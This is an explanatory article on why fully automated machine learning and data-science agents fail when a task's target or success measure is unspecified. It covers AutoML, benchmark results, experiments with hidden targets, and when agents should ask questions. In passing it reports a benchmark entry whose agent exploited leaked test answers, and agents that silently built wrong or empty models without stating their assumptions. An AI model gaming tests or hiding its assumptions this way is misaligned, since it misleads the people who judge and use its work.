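# Limits of fully automated machine learning under ambiguity and distribution shift

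## What automated machine learning automates and what it takes as given

Automated machine learning is the use of software to build predictive models with little or no human work. A predictive model is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a patient or a house, and predicts something unknown about it, such as whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month or what the house will sell for. Many data scientists still build these models by hand, but two kinds of software can now do much of the work. AutoML software tries many combinations of methods and settings and keeps the one that scores best on data held back from training. A data-science agent is a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that writes the code for a predictive model, runs it and revises it based on the results, all by itself. Both produce a pipeline, the full sequence of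 steps from raw data to a working predictive model.

Automated machine learning works best when someone has already decided what to predict and how to score it, and when future cases resemble past ones. Many real problems don't meet one or both of these conditions. A hospital may want to help "the patients most at risk" without specifying the risk, and a model trained on last year's customers may have to make predictions about next year's.

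### Learning from past cases

Most predictive models are built by supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and it has records of 4,000 past appointments. Each record contains some inputs (the patient's age, the weekday, the date of booking) and an outcome, attended or missed. The outcome is the target, the quantity the model predicts. A learning algorithm takes the records and returns a function $f$ that turns the inputs $x$ of a new appointment into a prediction $f(x)$.

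A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction is when the true outcome is $y$. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The clinic cares about appointments still to come, so what it would like to make small is the expected loss

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

the average loss over all the cases that the distribution $P$ might produce. $P$ fixes how often each combination of inputs and outcome turns up, and nobody knows it. The clinic can only average the loss over the records it has. That average is a fair estimate of $R(f)$ on one assumption, that past records and future appointments are independent draws from the same $P$.

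A second requirement is that the algorithm must not have learned from the records used to estimate its performance, since a flexible algorithm can memorise its examples and score perfectly on them while predicting new cases badly. Practitioners therefore divide the data into three sets. The algorithm fits models to the training data. Practitioners then compare these models on the validation data, and a model's performance there is its validation score. They leave the test data untouched until the end, because the best score among many models is partly due to luck.

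The assumption that old and new appointments come from a single distribution $P$ is a claim about the world, and splitting the old records more carefully cannot establish it. If the clinic starts sending text reminders next month, the new appointments will come from a different distribution. Distribution shift is this difference between the data used to build a model and the new cases it is used on in deployment.

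### The search that AutoML carries out

Somebody still has to pick the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, the settings that an algorithm needs before training starts. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, treated the two decisions as one optimisation problem, now known as combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)}\in\mathcal{A},\;\lambda\in\Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big).$$

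Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of candidate algorithms and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of allowed settings for the $j$-th algorithm. The data are split into a training part and a validation part in $k$ ways. For each split, the algorithm learns a model from the training part, and $\mathcal{L}$ is that model's average loss on the validation part. The formula selects the combination of algorithm and settings with the lowest loss, averaged over the splits.

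Suppose the clinic puts 1,000 records aside for testing and divides the other 3,000 into three blocks, each of which takes one turn as validation data while the other two serve for training. It considers two algorithms. A decision tree asks a chain of yes-or-no questions about the appointment, and its setting is the greatest number of questions in a row, 3 or 12. A nearest-neighbour method looks up the most similar past appointments and goes with the majority, and its setting is how many it looks up, 1 or 25. With invented error rates, the search might look like this:

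| Algorithm and setting | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 3 questions | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree, 12 questions | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1 case | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Nearest neighbours, 25 cases | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Nearest neighbours with 25 cases does best, at 0.18. This result also shows why the algorithm and its settings should be chosen together. An analyst who first compared the algorithms at 12 questions and 1 neighbour would have chosen the tree (0.25 against 0.27), and tuning the tree would only have brought it down to 0.20. After the search, the clinic retrains the selected model on all 3,000 records and measures it once on the 1,000 test records.

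Real searches involve too many combinations to try them all. Auto-WEKA covered 27 basic classification algorithms, 12 methods that combine or modify other algorithms, and a range of ways to select inputs. It used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to decide which combination to try next. On 21 well-known datasets, Thornton and colleagues often got much better performance with Auto-WEKA than with the standard selection methods of the time. Matthias Feurer and colleagues brought the same idea to Python in 2015 with Auto-sklearn. It started its search from settings that had done well on similar datasets, and combined several of the good models it found into one predictor.

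Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) report in *Position*, a critique of AutoML by some of the field's leading researchers, that AutoML packages together had more than 100,000 downloads a month by 2024. They judge that the field has succeeded mainly at improving predictive performance, a narrow part of data scientists' work.

### From search programs to agents

Classic AutoML depends on human expertise to define the candidates it searches and cannot readily introduce a new algorithm, as *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out. Agents can instead search over anything that can be written as a program. *Pro² Agent* expresses the usual agent approach as $m^{*} = \arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}} h(m)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the space of valid programs and $h$ is the validation score. This is Auto-WEKA's formula with a vastly larger search space, except that it maximises a score where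 Auto-WEKA minimised a loss.

The agent reads the task description and inspects the data files, then writes a complete program that prepares the data, trains a model and computes a validation score. It then repeatedly runs and revises the program. If the program crashes, the agent uses the error message to repair the code. Otherwise, it checks the score and writes a changed version. AIDE, an early agent built for data-science competitions, keeps all versions in a tree and at each step drafts a new solution, debugs a broken one or improves a promising one.

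In an example from *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a given forum rule. The task page included a warning that the test data would contain rules absent from the training data. The agent's program turned comments and rules into numbers and fitted a simple statistical classifier to them. For validation, it left out one rule at a time, trained on the rest, and measured performance on the missing rule. A random split would have put comments on the same rule in both the training and validation data, making validation easier than the real task. The agent chose the harder and more realistic check, but it could do so because the task page included the warning about new rules.

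### How well agents do on well-specified tasks

The best-known test of such agents is *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model for a published dataset and scoring metric. An agent gets the description and the data, normally has 24 hours, and submits a file of predictions. The benchmark's code scores the file and ranks it against the human teams who took part. A bronze medal means roughly the top 10% in a competition with over 1,000 teams and the top 40% in one with fewer than 100. The main measure is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. In October 2024 the best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview model running inside AIDE, scored 16.9%.

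Progress since then has been fast. By February 2026, the top score on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* leaderboard was 61.33% among entries without known leakage (the use of information that will not be available in deployment). The leaderboard also lists an entry at 77.78%, marked because its developers noted that their agent had exploited leaked test answers. Jin and colleagues report that the leaderboard has since paused new submissions to keep results fair and comparable. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published a score of 76.0% for their agent with 48 hours per competition, the highest in a comparison that excludes the use of test-set feedback. In the standard 24 hours, the agent reached 70.7%, level with an earlier system. Each figure comes from one run, and the systems in the comparison used different language models and hardware.

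Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) reported a still higher rate in *Praxist* in August 2026, with medals on 80.0% of the tasks. This figure should be read with more care because, for each task, they counted the best officially graded attempt that passed their integrity review. Choosing the best attempt after grading raises the rate considerably. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's rate doubled, from 16.9% to 34.1%, when it had eight attempts and needed a medal on only one. Li and colleagues decline to compare their figure with the public leaderboard.

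Medals are also a coarse measure. In one competition, about spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. A submission at 0.99996 beats most of the field but wins no medal, as *MLE-World* (2026) points out. Percentile ranks are finer-grained, but the broad conclusion hardly depends on which measure is used, because Chen and colleagues' agent beat the median human team on 84.0% of the tasks. The conclusion also agrees with wider evidence that frontier models match skilled people on well-defined optimisation tasks.

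Chan and colleagues chose the 75 tasks to be well defined. They screened 586 competitions by hand and kept those with a thorough description, a measure they could compute themselves, and training and test data from the same distribution. A few tasks still have a gap in time, such as one that asks for predictions of fashion purchases in the week after the training data end. They acknowledge the limitation, noting that real AI research "often may not even have a clear problem statement" and that working out the data and the measure is part of the job. A medal rate of 76% is therefore strong evidence about what agents can do after someone else has defined the problem, the data and the measure.

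### What both kinds of system receive from outside

The Auto-WEKA formula minimises over algorithms and their settings. The data $D$ and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ are fixed beforehand, and the target is one chosen column of the data. The distribution $P$ of future cases does not appear in the formula, so past records stand in for it. Agents search a larger space, but a benchmark like MLE-bench still gives them the data, the loss, the target and the stand-in for future cases.

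The clinic first has to define the target, which includes deciding whether a patient who cancels an hour beforehand has "missed" the appointment. It then has to choose a measure of success, which sets how much each kind of error matters. *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) observes that people may tolerate disliking 40% of the songs a program recommends, whereas a 20% rate of false positives in recommended convictions would be appalling. The error rate alone does not show how serious the errors are. The target and the measure make up most of the framing, the choices that turn a goal and a dataset into a definite prediction problem.

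The third thing taken as given is the data, including which cases and inputs somebody recorded. The last is the population and period in which the model will be used. The clinic may intend the model for its current patients this winter or for a new branch in another town next year, and the 4,000 records are the same in both cases.

Lindauer and colleagues criticise AutoML tools designed as a "press-the-button-once system", because data scientists often discover hidden constraints and preferences only when they discuss intermediate results with subject experts.

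### What "fully automated" means

Automated machine learning (AutoML) tools differ in how much they automate. Some only tune hyperparameters, so a person still builds the pipeline, lists the settings to try and sets up the evaluation. With a full AutoML system, the person supplies a table, names the target column and picks a performance measure, and the software returns a finished pipeline. Lindauer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the systems with the most automation usually leave the least room for a user's own requirements.

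Language models are used across a similar range. *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026) describes engineers at one end who assemble components that a model suggests. Further along, frameworks automate single stages, such as finding errors in the data or constructing new inputs. At the far end, agents turn a task described in ordinary language into complete, validated code without help.

Even that last group mostly stops when the model is ready. Khuat and colleagues distinguish automated machine learning from a more demanding "autonomous" kind, and treat monitoring a model in use and adapting it to changing data as a key step from the first to the second. They think understanding the context and formulating the problem will probably be the last phase to need people, though they expect that to change eventually too. So when a developer describes a system as fully automated, this usually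 means that nobody intervenes between the system receiving a framed task and returning predictions. The description gives little information about who framed the task or who will notice if the model stops working.

### Three causes of failure

When an automated system produces a bad model, the trouble can have one of three sources, or a mixture of them.

One limit is missing information, which no amount of skill can make up for. For example, if the clinic plans to introduce text reminders but has no record of how patients respond to them, even the best system couldn't determine their effect from the clinic's data.

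Another kind of gap is a choice that no one has made. A colleague asked to book "the best train" has the full timetable and all the fares, but cannot choose between a cheaper train and a faster one until the traveller says whether price or speed matters more. Similarly, two managers at the clinic might need different models from the same records. One might want to phone likely absentees, so that a false alarm means a minute spent on an unnecessary call. The other might want to double-book those patients' slots, so that a false alarm leaves two patients waiting for one doctor.

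Missing skill is the familiar kind of failure, in which the evidence was available and a better system would have used it. For example, a traveller misses a train on Sunday after reading the weekday column of the timetable, although the Sunday times are printed beside it. In the clinic's case, the records might hold both the booking date and the appointment date, but the software never calculates the waiting time between them, which predicts absence well.

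Improving an automated system without changing its inputs can fix only the failures caused by missing skill. Suppose everything the system received is consistent with two situations. For example, reminders might work or not, or the manager might want to phone or to double-book. The system will behave the same way in both situations because its inputs are the same. If the situations call for different models, its answer will be wrong in at least one of them, however much computing power it has. Choosing at random does not avoid this, because the odds of each choice are also the same in both situations.

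Language models complicate the distinction between missing information and missing skill, because their inputs include what they absorbed in training. An agent trained on hospital studies of text reminders has relevant information that Auto-WEKA could never extract from a table. If the agent doesn't use that information, it lacks skill, whereas Auto-WEKA would lack the information itself. A capable agent may also recognize that the manager's purpose is unclear and ask about it, which is an improvement, but someone must still supply the answer as a new input.

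Different causes can produce much the same low score, so identifying the cause requires a comparison. One can give a stronger system the same inputs, or give the original system the missing fact or decision. If the stronger system succeeds, the original lacked skill. If the stronger system also fails, but the original succeeds once somebody states the purpose or supplies records from the new branch, people had left out something the system needed.

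## Tasks whose target or measure of success is left open

A task is ambiguous when the request and the data together allow more than one framing, and those framings call for different models. For example, a manager at the clinic might hand over the 4,000 appointment records and ask for "a model of missed appointments". The manager hasn't specified whether late cancellations count as missed, or whether the model will be judged on correct yes-or-no answers or on how well it ranks patients by risk.

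The second half of the definition matters because some open choices are harmless. If a request leaves unclear whether to predict house prices in pounds or in thousands of pounds, one model serves both readings. The choice between two measures of error often matters more. Suppose three houses look identical in the data and sold for £100,000, £100,000 and £400,000. With the same data and target, a model judged by its average squared error should predict the mean, £200,000, for such a house, while one judged by its average absolute error should predict the median, £100,000.

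Let $o$ be everything the system receives, $\mathcal{C}(o)$ the set of framings consistent with $o$, and $R_\theta(f)$ the expected loss of a model $f$ under the framing $\theta$. The task is ambiguous when no single $f$ comes close to minimizing $R_\theta$ for every $\theta$ in $\mathcal{C}(o)$.

A task can have one clear framing and still be noisy or difficult. In a noisy task, even the best model makes many errors because the inputs do not determine the outcome. For example, a reliable patient may miss a clinic appointment because their car breaks down. In a difficult task, the system is not capable enough to find a good model. Analysts can also agree on the question and still reach different answers, which is a separate problem.

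### How one company chose what to predict

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how this choice happens in practice. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers. A project manager wanted better leads. Some colleagues thought a lead's quality depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the particular dealer would finance. The target became the dealer's decision, and the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to finance them.

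Too few dealers shared their decisions, however, so the team looked for a substitute. Market research suggested that people with credit scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team chose to predict whether a person's score exceeded 500. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as approximate ranges. Many people fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff, and the best models did slightly better than a coin flip for them. The company eventually halted the project.

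Someone with a credit score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had financed similar people if the target was the dealer's decision, but CarCorp would have sent that person to nobody if the target was the credit score. Passi and Barocas decline to call either target fairer. Matching people to dealers gives more of them a chance of a loan but repeats any bias in dealers' past decisions, while the credit score threshold might lead dealers to consider people they would otherwise have overlooked. More data on past loans could not settle which of these effects matters more.

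CarCorp's staff worked out what "quality" meant as they went along, which complicates the idea that the manager knows the framing and merely forgot to mention it. The available data and the cost of buying more influenced the result more than any explicit discussion of values. Most data-science agents offer little help with this work. In *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) compared 45 agents across six stages of a project. Most concentrated on exploring data and building models, and neglected the initial stage of understanding what the business needs.

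### An experiment with hidden targets and measures

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a task's target or measure of success is missing. They made ambiguous versions of prediction tasks for which both were known. They hid the target in 51 tasks from DSBench, a benchmark of modelling problems with data in tables, and removed the measure of success from the descriptions of 61 tasks from MLE-bench. The original scoring code graded both versions, so stricter marking could not explain a lower score on the ambiguous version.

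One task originally asked agents to predict hourly bike rentals, which the training table listed in a column named "count". The researchers changed the request to ask for a "value", renamed the column "val_1", and replaced the names of the weather and calendar inputs with codes. They then added a decoy target named "val_2". In 20 of the 51 tasks, the real target was named "val_2" and the decoy "val_1", so an agent could not succeed by always choosing the first column.

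The decoy had to look as credible as the real target. To make it, the researchers selected inputs that were only weakly correlated with the target, put them on a common scale, and added them up to give each row a score. They then assigned the real target's values to the rows in order of score, with the smallest value going to the lowest-scoring row. For example, if four hours had 10, 20, 30 and 40 rentals and scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, their decoy values would be 30, 10, 40 and 20. The decoy therefore contains the same numbers as the target but follows a different pattern. Finally, they added noise until a standard algorithm could predict the decoy about as well as the target. Performance on the two was within 0.05 on the relevant metric in 40 of the 51 tasks, though the gap remained above 0.10 in seven.

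Stoisser and colleagues also checked whether the files contained clues to the real target. They tried six ways to identify it, including comparing how easy the columns were to predict and asking leading language models. These methods were right 49% to 63% of the time, and none was statistically distinguishable from a coin flip. With only 51 tasks, the check could have missed a weak clue but would have detected a strong one.

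The five agents used the same coding software with different language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent worked under three conditions. It received the full task, the ambiguous task with no way to ask anything, or the ambiguous task with the chance to ask one question of under 50 words before modelling. Another language model, which knew the intended framing, answered truthfully. The results for the hidden targets were as follows, with scores from 0 to 1:

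| Agent's model | Score, full task | Score, ambiguous | Score, one question allowed | Wrong target, ambiguous | Wrong target, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

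When the agents could not ask a question, they predicted the wrong target in 39% to 63% of tasks, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Their scores fell by 0.10 to 0.29, and the more powerful models had no consistent advantage. Agents that could ask one question recovered 60% to 89% of the lost score.

In the bike task, Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the two columns were the numbers of casual and registered riders. Those numbers add up to total rentals in the original dataset, so the agent added the columns and trained a model on the sum. The program ran without errors and produced a valid prediction file, but the predictions were for the wrong quantity. The score dropped from 0.937 on the full task to 0.692, and returned to 0.937 when the agent was allowed to ask a question.

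Hiding the measure of success lowered scores less, by 0.04 to 0.09 from starting points between 0.11 and 0.31, and the question recovered nearly all of the loss. The two sets of tasks come from different benchmarks, so the losses are not directly comparable. One task was to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum would succeed. The hidden measure was how well a submission ranked the requests by their probability of success, but Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted plain yes-or-no answers, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. After a question, it scored 0.609.

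When agents could not ask a question, they built a serious model for the wrong measure in 5% to 18% of these tasks. In another 8% to 49%, they submitted something close to no model, such as the same prediction for every case, which Stoisser and colleagues also count as a silent failure. When agents could ask, they built a serious model for the wrong measure in at most 3% of tasks. But four of the five agents still submitted close to no model about as often, so the missing measure probably did not cause most of those submissions.

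### Whether agents ask at the right times

A good agent would ask for clarification on every ambiguous task and on none of the fully specified ones. Stoisser and colleagues tested this with two instructions. The permissive instruction told the agent that it could ask one question. The conservative instruction told it to ask only if it could not resolve the ambiguity from the request and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions.

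Under the permissive instruction, agents asked about roughly 79% to 100% of the ambiguous tasks, but also about roughly 33% to 100% of the fully specified ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about every task, and 88% of its questions on the fully specified DSBench tasks were about style. The conservative instruction cut unnecessary questions to 8% or less but also reduced useful ones. Under it, GPT-5.4 asked about only 33% of the tasks with a hidden target and none of those with a hidden measure of success.

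Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better under the same conservative instruction. It asked for clarification on 94% of the tasks with a hidden target and 70% of those with a hidden measure, and never asked unnecessarily. This result weakens Stoisser and colleagues' conclusion that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask. That one of the five agents came fairly close to doing so suggests that the others could learn it through training.

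Agents can also notice an ambiguity without telling the user about it. When the target was hidden and the agents could not ask questions, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the problem in its working in 64% of runs, but none of its final answers invited the user to correct its assumption. No agent invited correction in more than 4% of runs. When the measure was hidden, the agents hardly ever noted the problem even in their working.

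One explanation is that a missing measure doesn't stop the program from running, so an agent that asks only when it is stuck can finish the wrong job without asking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found a similar pattern in 48 computer tasks. When they made the goal unclear, completion fell by 57 percentage points, partly because agents paused to ask and nobody replied. When they made the restrictions unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended restrictions fell by 73. They estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the violations.

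The same problem appears in tasks outside *Ambig-DS*. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 completed 86% of the benchmark's database tasks when given full information, but 17% when it had to ask a person for missing details. The model detected only 23% of the gaps.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models in November 2026 on 43 planning tasks in which a person knew facts that the records lacked, such as a driver having to be back by 10:00. These are mostly gaps in information, though some of the hidden facts change what the plan should achieve. Plans were scored by loss, from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that cannot be carried out. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 when it received every fact, but 0.60 on its first plan when it had to ask for them.

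Asking more questions would not necessarily have helped. Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with a lookalike, a similar fact that left the best plan unchanged, such as a return time for a driver who would finish early anyway. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the lookalikes, so they were only slightly more likely to uncover an important fact than a lookalike.

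### Why a system that never asks must sometimes be wrong

The case for a limit on full automation does not depend on how well current agents perform. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several framings fit the request and the data.
2. These framings lead to different models.
3. Nothing available to the system tells them apart.
4. Therefore, a system that does not ask must sometimes build the wrong model.

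The size of the limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose the manager wants framing A with probability $p$ and framing B otherwise. The system sees the same files in both cases, so it chooses A with the same probability $q$ in both. Its chance of being wrong is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

The best policy is to always choose the likelier framing, which leaves an error rate of $\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the two framings. This is 50% if the framings are equally likely and 5% if one has a probability of 95%. Greater skill can reduce a system's error rate to this minimum but no further. The argument therefore proves that some errors are unavoidable, but it doesn't establish whether they are common.

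Stoisser and colleagues manufactured the ambiguity in their tasks. Nobody would want a model of the decoy, and real tables seldom have columns named "val_1" and "val_2". They say that their figures do not estimate how often data-science tasks are ambiguous. But CarCorp shows that several framings can fit a real business request, and everyday use of agents provides some evidence too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped of its own accord, 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. These figures cover software work of all kinds, so the frequency of ambiguity in prediction tasks remains unknown.

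Different framings of a task can produce models that differ little in practice. For example, if two possible targets nearly always rise and fall together, a model of one will serve for the other. A system can check this without help by building a model for each framing and comparing their predictions. If the predictions disagree, the choice of framing has consequences. *FairTargetSim* (2024) demonstrates such consequences with real psychometric test data. Users define two targets for a hiring model, and the software builds both models and displays how they differ in fairness and performance.

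In practice, the third premise is the easiest to avoid. Stoisser and colleagues removed the meaningful column names, but an agent inside a company could read those names, along with old project documents and the manager's earlier requests. Such context can make one framing much likelier than the others, which reduces the lower bound on errors. It can also mislead an agent, as in the bike task, where the agent chose the wrong target because of its guess about the original columns of a public dataset. And context can only supply decisions that somebody has already made. At CarCorp, an agent could not have learned what "quality" meant from any document while the staff were still arguing about it.

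Another criticism is that the agents were not invited to ask questions, which is fair for the headline figures. The instructions told them to run the code and produce a file, and in the ambiguous condition nobody was there to answer. The wrong-target rates of 39% to 63% therefore measure how often agents guess wrong when they have to guess, not whether they would have asked if they could. The tests with the two instructions do provide evidence on that, and their results varied greatly between models. Still, even an agent with no way to ask could have stated its assumption in the final answer.

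Finally, the limit applies to anyone who works without asking questions, not just to software. A person with the same anonymous files would also have to guess. An experienced analyst would hope to do better by noticing the problem and going back to the manager. An agent can avoid the limit by doing the same, or by building both models and letting the manager choose, which is a way of asking later.

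### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take up people's time, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong framing and $c$ the cost of the question. Guessing has an expected cost of $pL$. Asking costs $c$, if the answer settles the matter. Asking therefore pays when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose the clinic's agent estimates a 70% chance that the manager wants to phone likely absentees and a 30% chance that she wants to double-book their slots. Building the wrong model would waste £2,000 of staff time before anyone noticed, and a question takes £20 of the manager's time. The expected cost of guessing is 0.3 × £2,000 = £600, so the agent should ask. It should ask even if the chance of a wrong guess is only 2%, because the break-even point is £20 / £2,000, or 1%.

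Now suppose the agent has no idea whether the manager would prefer blue or green charts, and changing the colour later would cost £5. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.5 × £5 = £2.50, so the agent should pick one. An agent that asked whenever it was uncertain enough would wrongly ask about the colour and guess the purpose, because it is less certain about the colour. The stakes are usually high when framing the task because an error there affects every prediction, whereas a model could pass a doubtful prediction about a single patient to a person.

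Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form of this rule. The agent has a belief $b(\theta)$ about what the user wants, and $U(\theta, a)$ is the value of action $a$ if the user wants $\theta$. Acting now is worth

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If the agent asks question $q$ and receives answer $y$, its belief changes to $b_y$. The value of the question is the expected improvement,

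$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent should ask the question with the highest value, provided that this exceeds its cost. With two framings and an answer that settles the matter, the value is simply $pL$. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers had fixed the stakes in advance, for example by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. In a real project someone would have to tell the agent how bad a wrong target would be, and this too may be a choice that nobody has made.

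People do not always give useful answers. If only half the manager's answers settled the matter, the expected saving in the clinic example would fall from £600 to £300. Tang and colleagues found that after an agent proposed a wrong plan, people's replies left out the fact that would correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. Tests with simulated users can therefore overstate how easily an agent will recover from a mistake.

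An agent can also learn what the user wants by acting first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts what the agent would learn from a user's correction as part of an action's value. If a trial model takes ten minutes to build and the agent states which target it used, a wrong guess may be less trouble than interrupting the user to ask. But the user can correct only the assumptions she can see, and the agents in *Ambig-DS* almost never presented theirs as open to correction.

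### Training agents to ask

Part of the problem may be how developers train language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that this training mainly teaches models to answer questions and gives them little guidance on when they need clarification. Anthropic already trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

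Several projects in 2026 trained models to judge the value of a question. In October, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, sometimes making it ask a particular question first and sometimes letting it continue as it wished. The question's value to that agent is the difference in average success between the two sets of runs. A second, smaller model learns to predict this value, and the system asks only when the prediction is positive. This discourages questions that are informative but don't help the agent complete the task. For instance, if two flights have the same airline but different arrival times, asking which airline the traveller prefers cannot help to choose between them. With a small open model, the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and it beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage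 points in a travel-planning test.

Some of this training carries over from simulated users to real ones. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. They then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. The trained model helped people match a reference image more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time.

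The nearest evidence comes from work with databases, which does not involve choosing a target for a predictive model. In *DSABench* (2026), agents identified exactly the right data sources 18–20% of the time without asking a question and 58–61% of the time after one question. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents writing database queries often stopped asking questions while parts of the request were still unclear. Making them ask more improved the results, but each extra question helped less.

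Huang et al. and M R et al. both train agents in environments that contain a fixed goal for the agent to discover. This suits a manager who knows what she wants but has not said it. But at CarCorp, if an agent had asked what "quality" meant, several people would have had to discuss it, and their answer would have changed when they learned how little data the dealers had shared.

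## Questions that several sound analyses answer differently

Analysts can agree on a question and still disagree about the answer. Suppose the clinic's manager asks whether a longer wait after booking makes patients more likely to miss their appointments, and everyone accepts her definition of "missed". An analyst must still decide whether to exclude appointments that the clinic rescheduled, and which other variables to adjust for, such as age, since older patients might both book earlier and attend more reliably. The analyst must also choose whether to treat every extra day of waiting alike or compare short waits with long ones, and how to allow for patients who appear in the records many times when calculating the margin of error. If these four choices have two, four, two and two options, there are 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible analyses, and a competent analyst could defend most of them.

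A validation score cannot show which of the 32 estimates is right. Software can check predictions of missed appointments against the clinic's records, but no record contains the true effect of waiting.

Researchers call each such choice a fork and each complete path through the forks a specification. A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications. A specification curve plots their estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. Four of the clinic's specifications might look like this, with invented numbers:

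| Extra absences per 100 appointments, for each week of waiting | Rescheduled appointments | Adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Excluded | Yes |
| 0.1 | Included | Yes |
| 1.1 | Excluded | No |
| 1.4 | Included | No |

Here the adjustment for age makes most of the difference and the exclusion makes very little.

### Studies of human analysts

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Many Analysts, One Dataset*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The journal version, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, reports estimates from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. By the usual convention, a result is significant when its p-value is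 below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables. Their prior beliefs, expertise and peer ratings for quality did not readily explain the differences in their results.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The analytical features the researchers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE*.

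In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that these teams were testing more than one hypothesis. The data contained two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The two positions are compatible. The teams did disagree, partly because the hypothesis was too loose to have a single answer.

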